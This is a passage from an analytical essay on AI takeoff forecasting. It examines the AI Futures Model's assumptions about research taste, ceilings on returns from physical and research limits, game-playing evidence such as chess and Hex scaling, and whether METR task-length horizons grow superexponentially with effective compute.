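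These probabilities are hard to compare with the 38% from the AI Futures Model because Forethought counts all cognitive labour, while the calculation of b counts only taste. Forethought also assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiment compute, at a steady rate of exchange. In the AI Futures Model, coding labour helps less and less as compute becomes the bottleneck.

### How much limits delay superintelligence

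The developers of the AI Futures Model think that limits usually slow the takeoff to superintelligence only somewhat. The logistic cap can put numbers on this. Its formula is equivalent to

1/C = 1/U + 1/L

With constant throughput, the time a company needs for a small software improvement is proportional to S^β/C. The total time is therefore the time the company would need without a ceiling plus a delay proportional to 1/L, so a ceiling ten times higher causes a tenth of the delay.

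With the December parameters, going from the level of the top researcher to 9.3 SDs takes 4.6 OOMs of software progress. A ceiling of 37, ten times the top researcher's taste, increases the OOMs needed by 55%, and a ceiling of 370, a hundred times that taste, increases them by 6%. If m is 0.65 instead of 0.248, which gives a b of 0.7, the increases are 37% and 4%. In these cases, "somewhat" is a fair description of the higher ceiling's effect but understates the lower ceiling's.

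The delay is only 55%, even though the AI's taste at the end is less than half of what the exponential predicts. Most of the progress happens at lower levels of taste, where the ceiling has less effect. When progress accelerates, the later stages also take up little of the total time. At b = 0.7, the first four doublings take 76% of the time that infinitely many would take. A ceiling that interfered only after those four would greatly reduce how capable the AI eventually became, but would hardly change when it became 16 times better.

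The result depends on how forecasters define superintelligence. On the SD scale, an AI at 9.3 SDs qualifies regardless of how valuable its taste is. If the definition were instead a T of 50, an AI whose T is capped at 37 would never qualify.

The developers' overall forecasts also include compute growth, which the calculation of b leaves out. Most simulations do not accelerate through taste alone, but more compute and better coding automation make up for some of the missing acceleration. With Lifland's December parameters, 26% of simulations go from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year and 43% in less than three years. Kwa noted that the median simulation took 5 years, and that the time depends most on how quickly AI taste improves with effective compute.

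Lifland's own forecast has a faster takeoff than the model's. He raised the chance of a takeoff in less than a year to 30% and in less than three years to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also expects companies with abundant AI labour to choose research that needs less compute. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview published in August but apparently recorded some months earlier, he gave a median of two years for takeoff and an 80th percentile of ten years or perhaps more. His forecasts of when AI will reach earlier milestones have a long tail, which he attributes partly to the slower growth in compute and research staff that he expects in the 2030s.

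Kwa's simpler model has no acceleration from taste, and its growth can be superexponential only if the inputs themselves grow superexponentially. Even so, in most of its simulations, growing compute and the automation of more tasks are enough to raise software efficiency by a factor of 1,000 to 10 million by 2035, and research output by a factor of 300 to 3,000.

Lifland expects AIs to run into limits. When the interviewer suggested that every AI might expect a better one to replace it, Lifland objected that "There are limits to intelligence." The interviewer replied that reaching them might take ages, and Lifland said that he and his colleagues expected otherwise. His position is consistent with limits having little effect on when superintelligence arrives, provided that they lie well above 9.3 SDs and AIs reach them quickly. With a ceiling of 37 and the December parameters, software progress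 at 9.3 SDs would already be less than half as fast as the exponential predicts.

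## What could set the ceiling

A ceiling of 37 on research taste would change forecasts far more than a ceiling of 370, so it matters what would set the ceiling. Most of the limits on AI progress that forecasters list do not affect this curve.

Shortages of chips, electricity, money, training data or new software ideas slow the growth of effective compute (E). Capability then arrives later, but each tenfold increase in E still multiplies capability by the same factor as before. A shortage could also end the curve of capability against E by stopping E from growing. The curve bends only when returns fall, meaning that each tenfold increase in E multiplies capability by a smaller factor than the last.

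### How much effective compute physics allows

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a short research note, estimates how much further E could grow if regulation, money and other human constraints did not limit it. It describes its methods as rough.

The software estimate starts from the human brain. Forethought puts the computation a person does while growing up and learning at 10^24 FLOP, or 10^15 operations a second for about 30 years. In March 2025, it assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP, by repeating the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of those operations were as useful as one of the brain's, software would have to improve by 5 OOMs to learn as efficiently as a person.

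Forethought then adds 4 to 10 OOMs for improvements on the brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study and often learn from poor material. Evolution also had to fit the brain into a body, and it searched blindly. The total is 9 to 15 OOMs, with a midpoint of 12.

Landauer's principle limits the energy efficiency of chips, because erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. One joule allows at most 3 × 10^20 erasures. At about ten erasures per operation, a chip at this limit would do 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, against about 10^13 today, which leaves room for roughly 6 OOMs of improvement. The current kind of chip can achieve only about 2 of them. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go further.

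The last source is making more chips. Forethought estimates that AI uses 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could rise 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these increases would give 5 OOMs. Collecting all of the Sun's output would add 9 more.

The last column below shows what an AI's taste would become if it started at the median researcher's level and the December 2025 power law held indefinitely.

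| Source of growth | OOMs | Running total | Taste multiplier (T) at that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 12 | 950 |
| Better chips | 6 | 18 | 29,000 |
| More chips, solar power on Earth | 5 | 23 | 500,000 |
| More chips, the Sun's whole output | 9 | 32 | 86 million |

If T were 86 million, a company would learn as much from one experiment chosen by the AI as from 86 million chosen by the median researcher, which is hard to believe. If the physical limits are anywhere near this far away, returns must fall long before inputs run out, so a ceiling of 37 or 370 would have to come from falling returns.

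The software figure is the least certain. Tom Davidson of Forethought said in an online discussion that he estimated the limits beyond the brain by asking people to guess how large the gains would be, then having others review the answers. He called the results "especially speculative" and agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than his simulations allowed. The 5 OOMs below the brain's level are uncertain too. Evolution may have done part of the training in advance, much as pre-training precedes fine-tuning, in which case the 10^24 FLOP of a single lifetime would understate the compute human learning requires.

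*intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, the LessWrong post arguing that ability rises linearly with log E, is much less optimistic. It estimates that going from IQ 100 to IQ 1000 would take about 18 OOMs, at 50 points per OOM. Heat limits further improvement in processors to about 5 OOMs, and silicon probably stops well short of that. The post doubts that better algorithms would give much more than another 5. The remaining 8 or so would have to come from building more chips and power stations, and data centres already use about 1% of electricity.

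The two sources roughly agree about heat but disagree about software. The contributor's 5 OOMs for software would, in Forethought's view, only bring AI level with the brain. Neither source has much evidence about how far past the brain software can go. With only 10 OOMs, the December power law would stop at a T of about 300.

The estimate of 18 OOMs is no more certain. The contributor's range of 25 to 100 points per OOM implies anywhere from 36 OOMs down to 9. Forethought estimates that software improvements alone could supply 9 OOMs, but 36 is more than it estimates is possible using all of the Sun's energy. The AI Futures Model's 1.35 SDs per OOM is about 20 points, which would require 44 OOMs.

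Physical limits restrict how fast compute can grow as well as how much of it there can be. The contributor points out that lifting the material of Jupiter and the other gas giants out of their gravity would take centuries of the Sun's entire output. Paying for chips becomes a constraint long before that.

### What a compute slowdown does to the forecast

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses time horizon as its measure of capability and concludes that if compute grows half as fast, time horizon also grows half as fast.

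They begin with two assumptions. Time horizon (Y) depends on effective compute, the product of training compute (F) and software efficiency (S), through some smooth function whose shape they leave open. Software efficiency improves according to

dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β)·K^λ

Here K is the compute a company spends on experiments, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. The equation is close to the AI Futures Model's, but it leaves out research labour and taste, so only experiment compute produces software progress.

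The rest follows in four steps. Write g for a growth rate, so that g_Y is the growth rate of time horizon.

1. Since Y depends only on S·F, its growth rate is g_Y = p·(g_F + g_S). The number p is the percentage by which time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.
2. Dividing the software equation by S shows that g_S is proportional to K^λ / S^β. If K grows steadily, g_S settles at the value that keeps this ratio constant, which is g_S = (λ/β)·g_K. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that it gets most of the way there within months.
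3. If training compute and experiment compute both grow at the same rate g as a company's total research compute, then g_Y = p·(1 + λ/β)·g.
4. From 2019 to 2025, time horizon and compute each grew at a roughly constant rate. So p must have been constant as well, and a constant p means that Y is a power law in E.

Halving g in the third step halves g_Y, because a company with less compute than it expected both trains smaller models and runs fewer experiments to improve its software. With their estimates of 0.45 for p and 0.95 for λ/β, nearly half of the reduction comes from slower software progress.

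The fourth step assumes that the trends will continue to reflect one power law, which data from 2019 to 2025 cannot guarantee. It also assumes that the historical growth rates were constant for these reasons and not because two changes happened to cancel out.

Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. They assumed that spending after 2030 keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate. In this forecast, an AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

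Harder milestones are delayed more because they fall further into the slow period. Suppose growth drops from g₁ to g₂ in 2028. A milestone that was due Δ years after 2028 now arrives Δ·g₁/g₂ years after 2028, so the delay is Δ(g₁/g₂ − 1), which is proportional to Δ. Since AIs reach any given task length at 50% reliability before they reach it at 80%, the 80% milestones are delayed more.

These delays show up only on a graph against calendar time, and the curve of time horizon against E stays as it was.

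The forecast's weak point is its assumption about labour. Whitfill and colleagues say their model rules out a takeoff driven by software alone and would stop being accurate once one began. METR's estimate in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI, suggests labour matters a good deal. When an appendix adds human researchers to the software equation, halving compute growth cuts time horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation assumes OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Labour counts for twice as much as experiment compute in the equation, so a rapidly growing supply of AI researchers could make up for much of the missing compute.

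### A shortage that looks like a bend

Whitfill and colleagues also checked whether p is constant when software does not change, by comparing models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within families over about four orders of magnitude of training compute. But the trend flattened at the top, as it would if returns were falling.

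Part of that came from the training data. Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same body of text, whereas developers usually train larger models on more text. The largest model therefore got less out of its compute than it could have. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training loss (the model's error at predicting text), the fit improved to 95%.

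A forecaster who counts only the operations performed can mistake a shortage of an input, such as data, for a ceiling on returns. The definition of effective compute, E, avoids this mistake in principle. In practice, people estimate E by multiplying FLOP by an average rate of software progress, which doesn't account for a particular model having too little data.

Data may become a common limit. The LessWrong contributor notes that each further tenfold increase in training compute needs more than three times as much data, and that some of it has to come from better minds than those that wrote the existing text. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check answers, so developers can generate good data automatically. In other fields, somebody has to do the research to produce it.

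Some bend remained after the correction. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a version in which p falls as compute grows, and it explained 97% of the variation. In that version, a compute slowdown delays AI's ability to do week-long tasks by seven years instead of two. The two limits compound, because falling returns increase the E that a milestone requires while E grows more slowly. The evidence is thin, with 30 data points from two model families, and the Qwen time horizons came from benchmark scores instead of direct measurement.

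### Games: returns above the best human

A task with a best possible answer must have a ceiling on returns. Sorting is a simple example. BubbleSort, a method from 1956, takes about 500 billion comparisons to sort a million items. QuickSort, from 1959, takes about 25 million on average, and no method that works by comparing pairs of items can average fewer than about 18.5 million on a randomly ordered list. People got within 35% of the limit in three years, so even an unlimited intelligence could have improved little on QuickSort.

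Board games also have perfect play. Humans can't reach it, but programs have covered much of the distance between human play and perfect play. Players' strength can be measured too. In the Elo system, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score ten points for every one the opponent scores.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected the records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a period in which the computing power they used grew 100-million-fold. Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, and a straight-line fit of Elo against the logarithm of compute explained 88% of the variation. In Go, the gain per tenfold increase was 246 points. Thompson and colleagues conclude that linear gains in performance require exponentially more compute, whereas economists usually assume a power law.

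That conclusion depends on how playing strength is measured. In the forum thread *The future of computer chess*, the chess programmer Larry Kaufman pointed out that a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in results. A gain of 242 points multiplies a player's expected ratio of points won to points lost by four, so the same data show a power law with an exponent of about 0.6. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) makes the same observation about programs that learned Connect Four and Pentago by playing themselves. Their Elo rose with the logarithm of training compute, so their playing strength, measured by this ratio, followed a power law.

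Chess programs kept improving after they surpassed the best human players. The highest rating any person has held is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and by July 2021 the best program had reached 3547. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* finds that by 2020 this progress had continued for at least 14 years, and Grace knew of no particular upper bound.

The slope of 242 probably overstates the gain per OOM of effective compute. Programs also got better at using their computers over those decades, so the 242 points per OOM of hardware include some gain from software. If software had contributed as many OOMs as hardware, the gain per OOM of E would be 121 points.

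#### Where chess levels off

Frederic Friedel, a founder of the chess company ChessBase, expects that no human or program will exceed a rating of about 4000. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026), Friedel argues that chess is a draw with best play. A player good enough to hold every position never loses, however strong the opponent, so the opponent's rating stops rising. Friedel's limit is about 1,100 points above Carlsen's level, while Carlsen is about 700 points above a typical professional, at 2200.

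John Kominek reached a similar figure by experiment. He had five versions of the chess program Stockfish play with different limits on the number of positions (nodes) they could examine per move, and posted the results in the same thread. Each version's results followed a distorted S-curve that approached about 4000. He attributes the limit to chess games being short. Once two programs make only about one mistake per thousand moves, nearly all their games are draws, but if games lasted a million moves, many more levels of skill would be possible above them. The limit also depends on the opening positions that testers choose, and another contributor to the thread put it at 4500.

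The gains shrank gradually in other experiments. In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, Stockfish needed fewer than 1,000 nodes a move to beat a good club player and fewer than 100,000 to beat an engine about as strong as the best humans. Each further doubling helped less, and the gains had almost vanished by 256 million nodes, more than 3 OOMs beyond what it needed to beat that engine. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that one program rose from 1,658 points with no search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches a move. Each tenfold increase up to 10,000 searches added about 360 points on average, and the increase from 10,000 to 100,000 added 137.

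That bend comes much earlier than a logistic curve would predict. If playing strength followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 4,000 points, a program at 3,200 would be at about 1% of the maximum strength, because 800 points is a factor of 100 in strength. The curve's slope should have fallen by about 1%, but the actual slope had fallen by more than 60%. A Gompertz curve with the same ceiling and end points predicts a gain of about 190 points for the last tenfold increase, which is closer but still too high.

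This is limited evidence because the program's neural network stayed the same while its search grew. The deepest searches also examined 16 positions at a time, which may have wasted some of them. In Kominek's comparison, newer versions of Stockfish play far better than older ones with the same number of nodes. Someone who improved software and search together would see a straighter line, as Thompson and colleagues did.

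#### A ceiling with no warning

The cleanest measurement comes from Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and rated them against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly at those sizes. Unlike the chess experiments, his also varied network size and training length, and he kept the best result at each level of compute.

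Once a model had enough compute to play better than at random, its rating rose by about 500 points per OOM until it reached perfect play, then stopped rising. Jones tried several curves and chose a straight line that goes flat at perfect play. Someone watching the ratings climb would have had very little warning of the ceiling. Each additional row and column on the board raised the compute needed for perfect play sevenfold, so perfect play on a 9×9 board took about 5 OOMs more compute than on a 3×3 board.

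Hex and chess therefore level off in different ways. One likely reason is that Hex has no draws. Any mistake can still lose the game, so a slightly better player keeps winning more often until nobody makes mistakes, whereas in chess a growing share of small mistakes no longer changes the result. The other likely reason is that Jones scaled everything at once.

Jones also noticed that a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. A toy model suggested by the AI researcher Paul Christiano has the same property. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time, whatever distribution the numbers come from.

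This resembles a researcher picking the best of n ideas, except that the value of research depends on how good the idea is, while the result of a game depends only on whose number is higher. Strength in a game is a power law in compute even if the best numbers barely differ. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, a researcher with ten times as many candidates would have the better top idea ten times out of eleven, but it would be only slightly better. The long straight lines in games are therefore weak evidence that research taste stays exponential.

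### Limits on research

A computational neuroscientist argues in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* that AI will level off at about the ability of a very intelligent person who has memorised all human knowledge. The essay lists several constraints and argues that any one of them is enough to end exponential growth. Some, such as the slowing of Moore's law and the exhaustion of internet text, concern inputs, and three others would reduce returns.

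#### Unpredictable systems

The essay compares the world to the weather, where small differences in the starting state grow until a forecast is useless. It says an AI a thousand times smarter could not avoid this problem.

The mathematics of such systems supports a weaker version of the claim. If errors grow by a constant factor each day, each tenfold improvement in the precision of the starting measurements adds a fixed number of days to the forecast. If errors double every two days, it adds 6.6 days. The length of a useful forecast is therefore at best linear in OOMs of precision, which makes it subexponential from the beginning, for people and AIs alike. Data from Thompson and colleagues have this shape, with each tenfold increase in computing power improving three-day weather forecasts by a third of a degree. Better reasoning does not extend an AI's forecasts unless the AI also gets better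 measurements.

Research taste faces a milder form of the problem, since nobody knows for certain what an experiment will show. The results of Baig and colleagues implied that experienced researchers get about 75% of a perfect judge's gain. If so, perfect judgement would be worth only a third more than theirs, however many SDs the judge was above the median. The calculation is rough, partly because the test measured agreement with other experts instead of actual results. But it puts the ceiling on judgement, which is one component of taste, inside or just above the human range. An AI would have to get any further advantage from thinking of better candidates or learning more from each result.

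#### Waiting for experiments

Some steps in research take a fixed time. Cells have to grow and patients have to be followed up, however clever the person who designed the study. Suppose such waiting takes up a share w of a project, and greater ability makes everything else U times as fast. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/U)

which can never exceed 1/w. This is almost the same formula as the capped exponential, with a ceiling of 1/w. If a tenth of the project is waiting, someone who does the rest 3.7 times as fast finishes the whole only 2.9 times as fast, and a factor of 50 shrinks to 8.5. The bend is visible among human researchers. A ceiling of 37 would require waiting to take up less than 3% of the time.

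Fields differ greatly in w. The neuroscientist cites "Eroom's law", the observation that drug discovery has become exponentially harder, and expects AIs to produce good hypotheses much faster than anyone can test them. Epoch AI's *the missing half of ai futurism debates* calls it quite plausible that AIs would get much better very quickly once they had automated AI research, but questions whether a great many expert AIs would be enough to build radical new technologies within a couple of years.

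Most of the waiting in AI research is for computers. The AI Futures Model already accounts for these delays as slower growth in E, with no change to the taste curve. Also lowering the taste ceiling because of them would count them twice.

#### The stock of good ideas

Oil drilling shows how using up the best options can offset gains from compute. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times as much computing power raised BP's rate of successful wells by 43 percentage points, but that the rate fell by 14 points a year at constant compute as the easier wells ran out. BP therefore had to about double its computing power every year to keep its success rate constant.

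In the AI Futures Model, β plays the same role for software. It limits inputs, because it slows software progress without changing how much taste an AI gets from a given E. Returns fall only if too few ideas are available at any one time for a better researcher to choose among.

The ceiling on taste could depend on how many distinct candidate ideas the field offers at a time, which nobody has counted. In the calculation about choosing the best of n ideas, the top human researcher considers 10 candidates and an AI at 9.3 SDs considers 1,000. By that calculation, taste would stop rising at 6.2 SDs if the field offered only 100 candidates, and the top human researcher would already be at the ceiling if it offered only 10.

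The stock also changes as research goes on. The LessWrong contributor says one result can make a nearly impossible problem merely hard, which is why several groups sometimes solve an old problem within weeks of each other. On this view there are always harder tasks, and the first minds able to attempt them find easy gains that no one else could reach. A commenter on the neuroscientist's essay also expected AI progress to follow an S-curve that levels off far above human ability, noting that human brains are limited by neurons that fire at most about 100 times a second and by the need to fit through the birth canal.

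AIs have already passed the essay's proposed ceiling in some fields, including competitive programming. The essay makes an exception for games such as Go, where an AI can practise in a perfect simulation. Programming contests are similar because a computer can check each answer in seconds. No comparable test exists yet for research that depends on slow or ambiguous experiments.

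## Task length against effective compute

A ceiling would bend the curve of research taste downwards, but the AI Futures Model assumes that the curve of time horizon bends upwards. In the model, each further OOM of effective compute multiplies the length of task an AI can complete by a larger factor than the last, until the length becomes infinite. The model uses time horizon to predict when AI will automate coding, and few of its other assumptions affect the predicted date as much.

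### How METR measures time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave AIs 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, that take people between one second and 30 hours. For example, picking out the shell script from a list of four file names takes about 3 seconds, and making a trading-strategy tester run 30 times faster takes 8 hours. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks. A task's length (t) is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. The researchers estimated t for 21 tasks that had no such times.

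Each AI then tries each task about eight times. Its chance of success (P) falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the AI's 50% time horizon. The slope β measures how sharply P falls as tasks get longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that this is an application of item response theory that uses the time people need for each task to measure its difficulty.

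The horizon rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Over those years it doubled every 207 days. Tadepalli gives a doubling time of 196 days for a similar period, based on METR's later, larger set of tasks. Horizons at 80% reliability are four to six times shorter than at 50%, but have doubled at almost the same rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, and that AIs usually finish several times faster. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that an AI can do every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer.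 People who know a codebase well are much faster.

### From release dates to effective compute

METR plots time horizon against each model's release date. The AI Futures Model plots it against the logarithm of effective compute, so a compute slowdown like the one Whitfill and colleagues modelled does not bend the curve.

To plot time horizon against effective compute instead of date, the developers simulate how effective compute, E, would grow with human researchers alone. They pair the value of E for each date with the horizon on METR's trend, then extend the new curve until it reaches the horizon they think an Automated Coder needs. The value of E at that point is the effective compute at which AI automates all coding. According to the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the model uses time horizon for nothing else.

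The conversion from calendar time to effective compute depends on how fast E has grown. At 1.7 OOMs a year, a task-length doubling every 196 days takes 0.91 OOMs, and one every 131 days, the rate since 2023, takes 0.61. An early attempt, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, plotted horizons against raw training compute instead. The slope in its title implies a doubling every 0.43 OOMs. The fit was loose, and using only four GPT models raised the figure to 0.59 OOMs.

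Those two figures understate the effective compute required, because software also improved between models. Tadepalli attributes 46% of horizon growth to better software. If training compute supplied the other 54%, the figures rise to 0.8 and 1.1 OOMs of effective compute.

### The doubling difficulty factor

The developers describe the shape of the curve with a single number, d, the ratio between the cost of one doubling and the cost of the doubling before it. Suppose the first doubling costs D OOMs. The second then costs dD, the third d²D, and n doublings cost

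x = D(1 + d + d² + … + d^(n−1)) = D(d^n − 1)/(d − 1)

where x is the number of OOMs added. Rearranging gives d^n = 1 + x(d − 1)/D. Taking logarithms gives n, and since n doublings multiply the starting horizon H0 by 2^n, the horizon is

H = H0·(1 + x(d − 1)/D)^(ln 2 / ln d)

The value of d decides which kind of curve this is:

- If d is 1, every doubling costs the same. The formula breaks down because ln 1 is zero, but as d approaches 1 it approaches H0·2^(x/D), the exponential.
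- If d is above 1, the exponent is positive and H grows as a power of x, which is subexponential. At d = 1.1 the power is 7.3. At d = 2 it is 1, so the horizon grows by equal amounts with each OOM. No value of d above 1 produces a ceiling.
- If d is below 1, the exponent is negative, and the bracket shrinks to zero at x = D/(1 − d). The horizon becomes infinite there, after a finite amount of effective compute.

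For example, if d = 1.1 and x is ten times what the first doubling requires (x = 10D), the bracket equals 2 and n is ln 2 / ln 1.1, or about 7.3 doublings instead of 10. If d = 0.9 and x = 9D, the bracket equals 0.1 and n is ln 0.1 / ln 0.9, or about 22 doublings instead of 9. With d still at 0.9, the bracket reaches 0 at x = 10D and the horizon becomes infinite.

| Effective compute added | Horizon, d = 1.1 | Horizon, d = 1 | Horizon, d = 0.9 |
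|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 3D | 7 hours | 8 hours | 10 hours |
| 5D | 19 hours | 32 hours | 96 hours |
| 9D | 107 hours | 512 hours | 3.8 million hours |
| 10D | 155 hours | 1,024 hours | infinite |

### How far d moves the forecast

The table below starts from a horizon of 5 hours, roughly METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and assumes that the first doubling takes 0.61 OOMs of effective compute. A working year is 2,000 hours. Lifland thinks an Automated Coder needs a horizon of about 125 years.

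| Target horizon | Doublings | OOMs, d = 0.9 | OOMs, d = 1 | OOMs, d = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.1 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 125 years | 15.6 | 4.9 | 9.5 | 21 |
| 125,000 years | 25.6 | 5.7 | 15.6 | 64 |

At 1.7 OOMs a year, AI would reach a task length of 125 years in about 3 years if d is 0.9, in less than 6 if d is 1, and in 12 if d is 1.1. Slower compute growth in the 2030s would widen these differences. Kwa found that changing d alone moves the model's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's other parameters, replacing the superexponential with an exponential delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months as well, the exponential gives 2030.

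Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP, pointed out that the target barely matters once the curve is close to its asymptote. In the table, making the target a thousand times longer adds 0.8 OOMs if d is 0.9 and 6.1 OOMs if d is 1. People who believe in the superexponential disagree about the target, but near the asymptote this disagreement has little effect. Kokotajlo agrees with Kwa that 125 years is "complete overkill" for shifting the bottleneck from coding to experiments and taste.

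But the exact value of d matters a lot. With a first doubling of 0.61 OOMs, the horizon becomes infinite after 6 OOMs if d is 0.9, after 12 if d is 0.95, and after 61 if d is 0.99. The last figure is nearly double the 32 OOMs that Forethought thinks physics allows. Lifland also argues that a d of 0.99 is superexponential but compounds too slowly to matter in practice.

He chose his values mainly by intuition. He judged how hard various jumps in task length are relative to one another, without looking at what his answers implied for d, then picked the d that best matched them. He also gave some weight to matching past data. In *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, published with *AI 2027*, he put 45% on a superexponential, 45% on an exponential and 10% on a subexponential. He now puts about 90% on a superexponential.

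### The argument for an infinite horizon

Kokotajlo argues from what he considers the natural meaning of the measure, in which an AI has a horizon of X if you are better off hiring a person for coding tasks much longer than X and using the AI for tasks much shorter than X. If an AI outperformed people at tasks of every length, no X would fit this definition, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity at any finite level of effective compute, so if such an AI is possible, the curve must at some point rise faster than an exponential.

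An appendix to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* also argues that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite horizon. It adds that such an AI could complete tasks of any length that people can, but would not necessarily be arbitrarily capable.

The argument implies where the curve must end, but little about its shape before then. The horizon could follow an exponential for years and then jump. Kokotajlo accepts this possibility, but replies that nobody knows when the jump would come, so the probability that it has happened still rises fairly smoothly.

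Lifland separately argues for a gradual bend on the grounds that each doubling of task length should take less progress than the one before. In his view, an AI must learn many different skills to go from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, but few new ones to go from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks, because an AI that can plan, notice its mistakes and correct them over a century already has most of what it needs. He admits that he has had trouble stating this intuition in a formally sound way.

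A toy model of Kokotajlo's, which he and a reader discussed on the AI Futures Project's blog, shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that performance on a task rises in a straight line with the time spent on it. The AI starts ahead because it knows more, but a person gains more from each further hour. The lines cross at

t* = (a₀ − h₀) / (h − a)

where a₀ and h₀ are the starting levels of the AI and the person, and a and h are their gains per hour. The AI is better at tasks shorter than t*, so t* is its horizon. If a catches up with h, the lines never cross and the horizon is infinite.

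The shape of the curve depends on how the gap h − a shrinks as effective compute grows. If the AI's head start stays the same and each OOM shrinks the gap by the same proportion, the gap never closes and the horizon grows exponentially forever. If each OOM shrinks the gap by the same amount, it closes at a finite E and the horizon follows a hyperbola. This is the case d = 0.5, where H = H0/(1 − x/2D). For d = 0.9, the gap must close much more gradually as it nears zero. Believing that AI will eventually outperform people at every length rules out the first case but allows any d below 1.

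### Objections

The reader, a physicist, replied that an AI needs only a finite horizon to be superhuman. Someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software does 10 years of it, so an AI that reliably completes 10-year tasks exceeds what any one programmer can do. Its horizon could then grow to 100 or 1,000 years without becoming infinite, just as chess programs kept improving steadily after they passed the best people. The reader also doubted the straight lines in the toy model, since performance usually rises more and more slowly as people or AIs spend longer on a problem.

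Kokotajlo and the reader disagree partly about what the scale measures. Kokotajlo compares the AI with a person who has as much time as the task needs, while the reader treats the horizon as the amount of work the AI can do, which is always finite for a finite machine. On the reader's definition, an exponential can pass through the human range without bending, but the forecaster then has to decide which finite horizon is enough to automate coding.

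METR's tasks cannot show which definition is right, because none takes longer than about 30 hours and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In a 2026 METR note on the measure's limits, Kwa calls the argument for an infinite horizon good but says that "months- or years-long" horizons are poorly defined. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that last months involve working with other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace somebody who gets regular feedback from a manager or that it can do the whole job alone, and METR has no tasks that distinguish between the two.

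A task's length also depends on whether its work can be divided among people. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. In a true long task, each step depends on the last, as in debugging a complex system where every fix exposes a new fault. Few 125-year tasks of this kind exist, and no one has completed one alone.

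Another problem is that the lengths come only from people who succeeded. Filan gives the example of a task that one person in 10,000 can do in an hour. An AI that succeeds 30% of the time is far better at it than people are, but still counts as not reaching a one-hour horizon. Lifland prefers to choose a typical person for the job and assume that they will eventually finish. That makes the scale coherent, but researchers would have to guess the lengths of hard tasks.

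The past data do not show a superexponential either. METR reports that an exponential fits the models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola does. Hilton, in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, considers it unreasonable to put more than about 5% on a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), David Rein of METR said the trend had probably become steeper but was still exponential, though he had little confidence in this. Lifland says his belief in an eventual superexponential does not depend much on past data, so neither the hyperbola's poor fit nor a recent acceleration should affect it much.

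*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a possible mechanism for the exponential. Suppose a task consists of n independent steps, and the AI makes a fatal error on each with probability ε. It completes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n, which falls to 50% when n is about 0.69/ε. An error rate of 1% gives a horizon of 69 steps, and a rate of 0.1% gives 693. Error rates typically fall as a power law in compute, so the horizon grows as a power law in compute, which is exponential in OOMs of compute.

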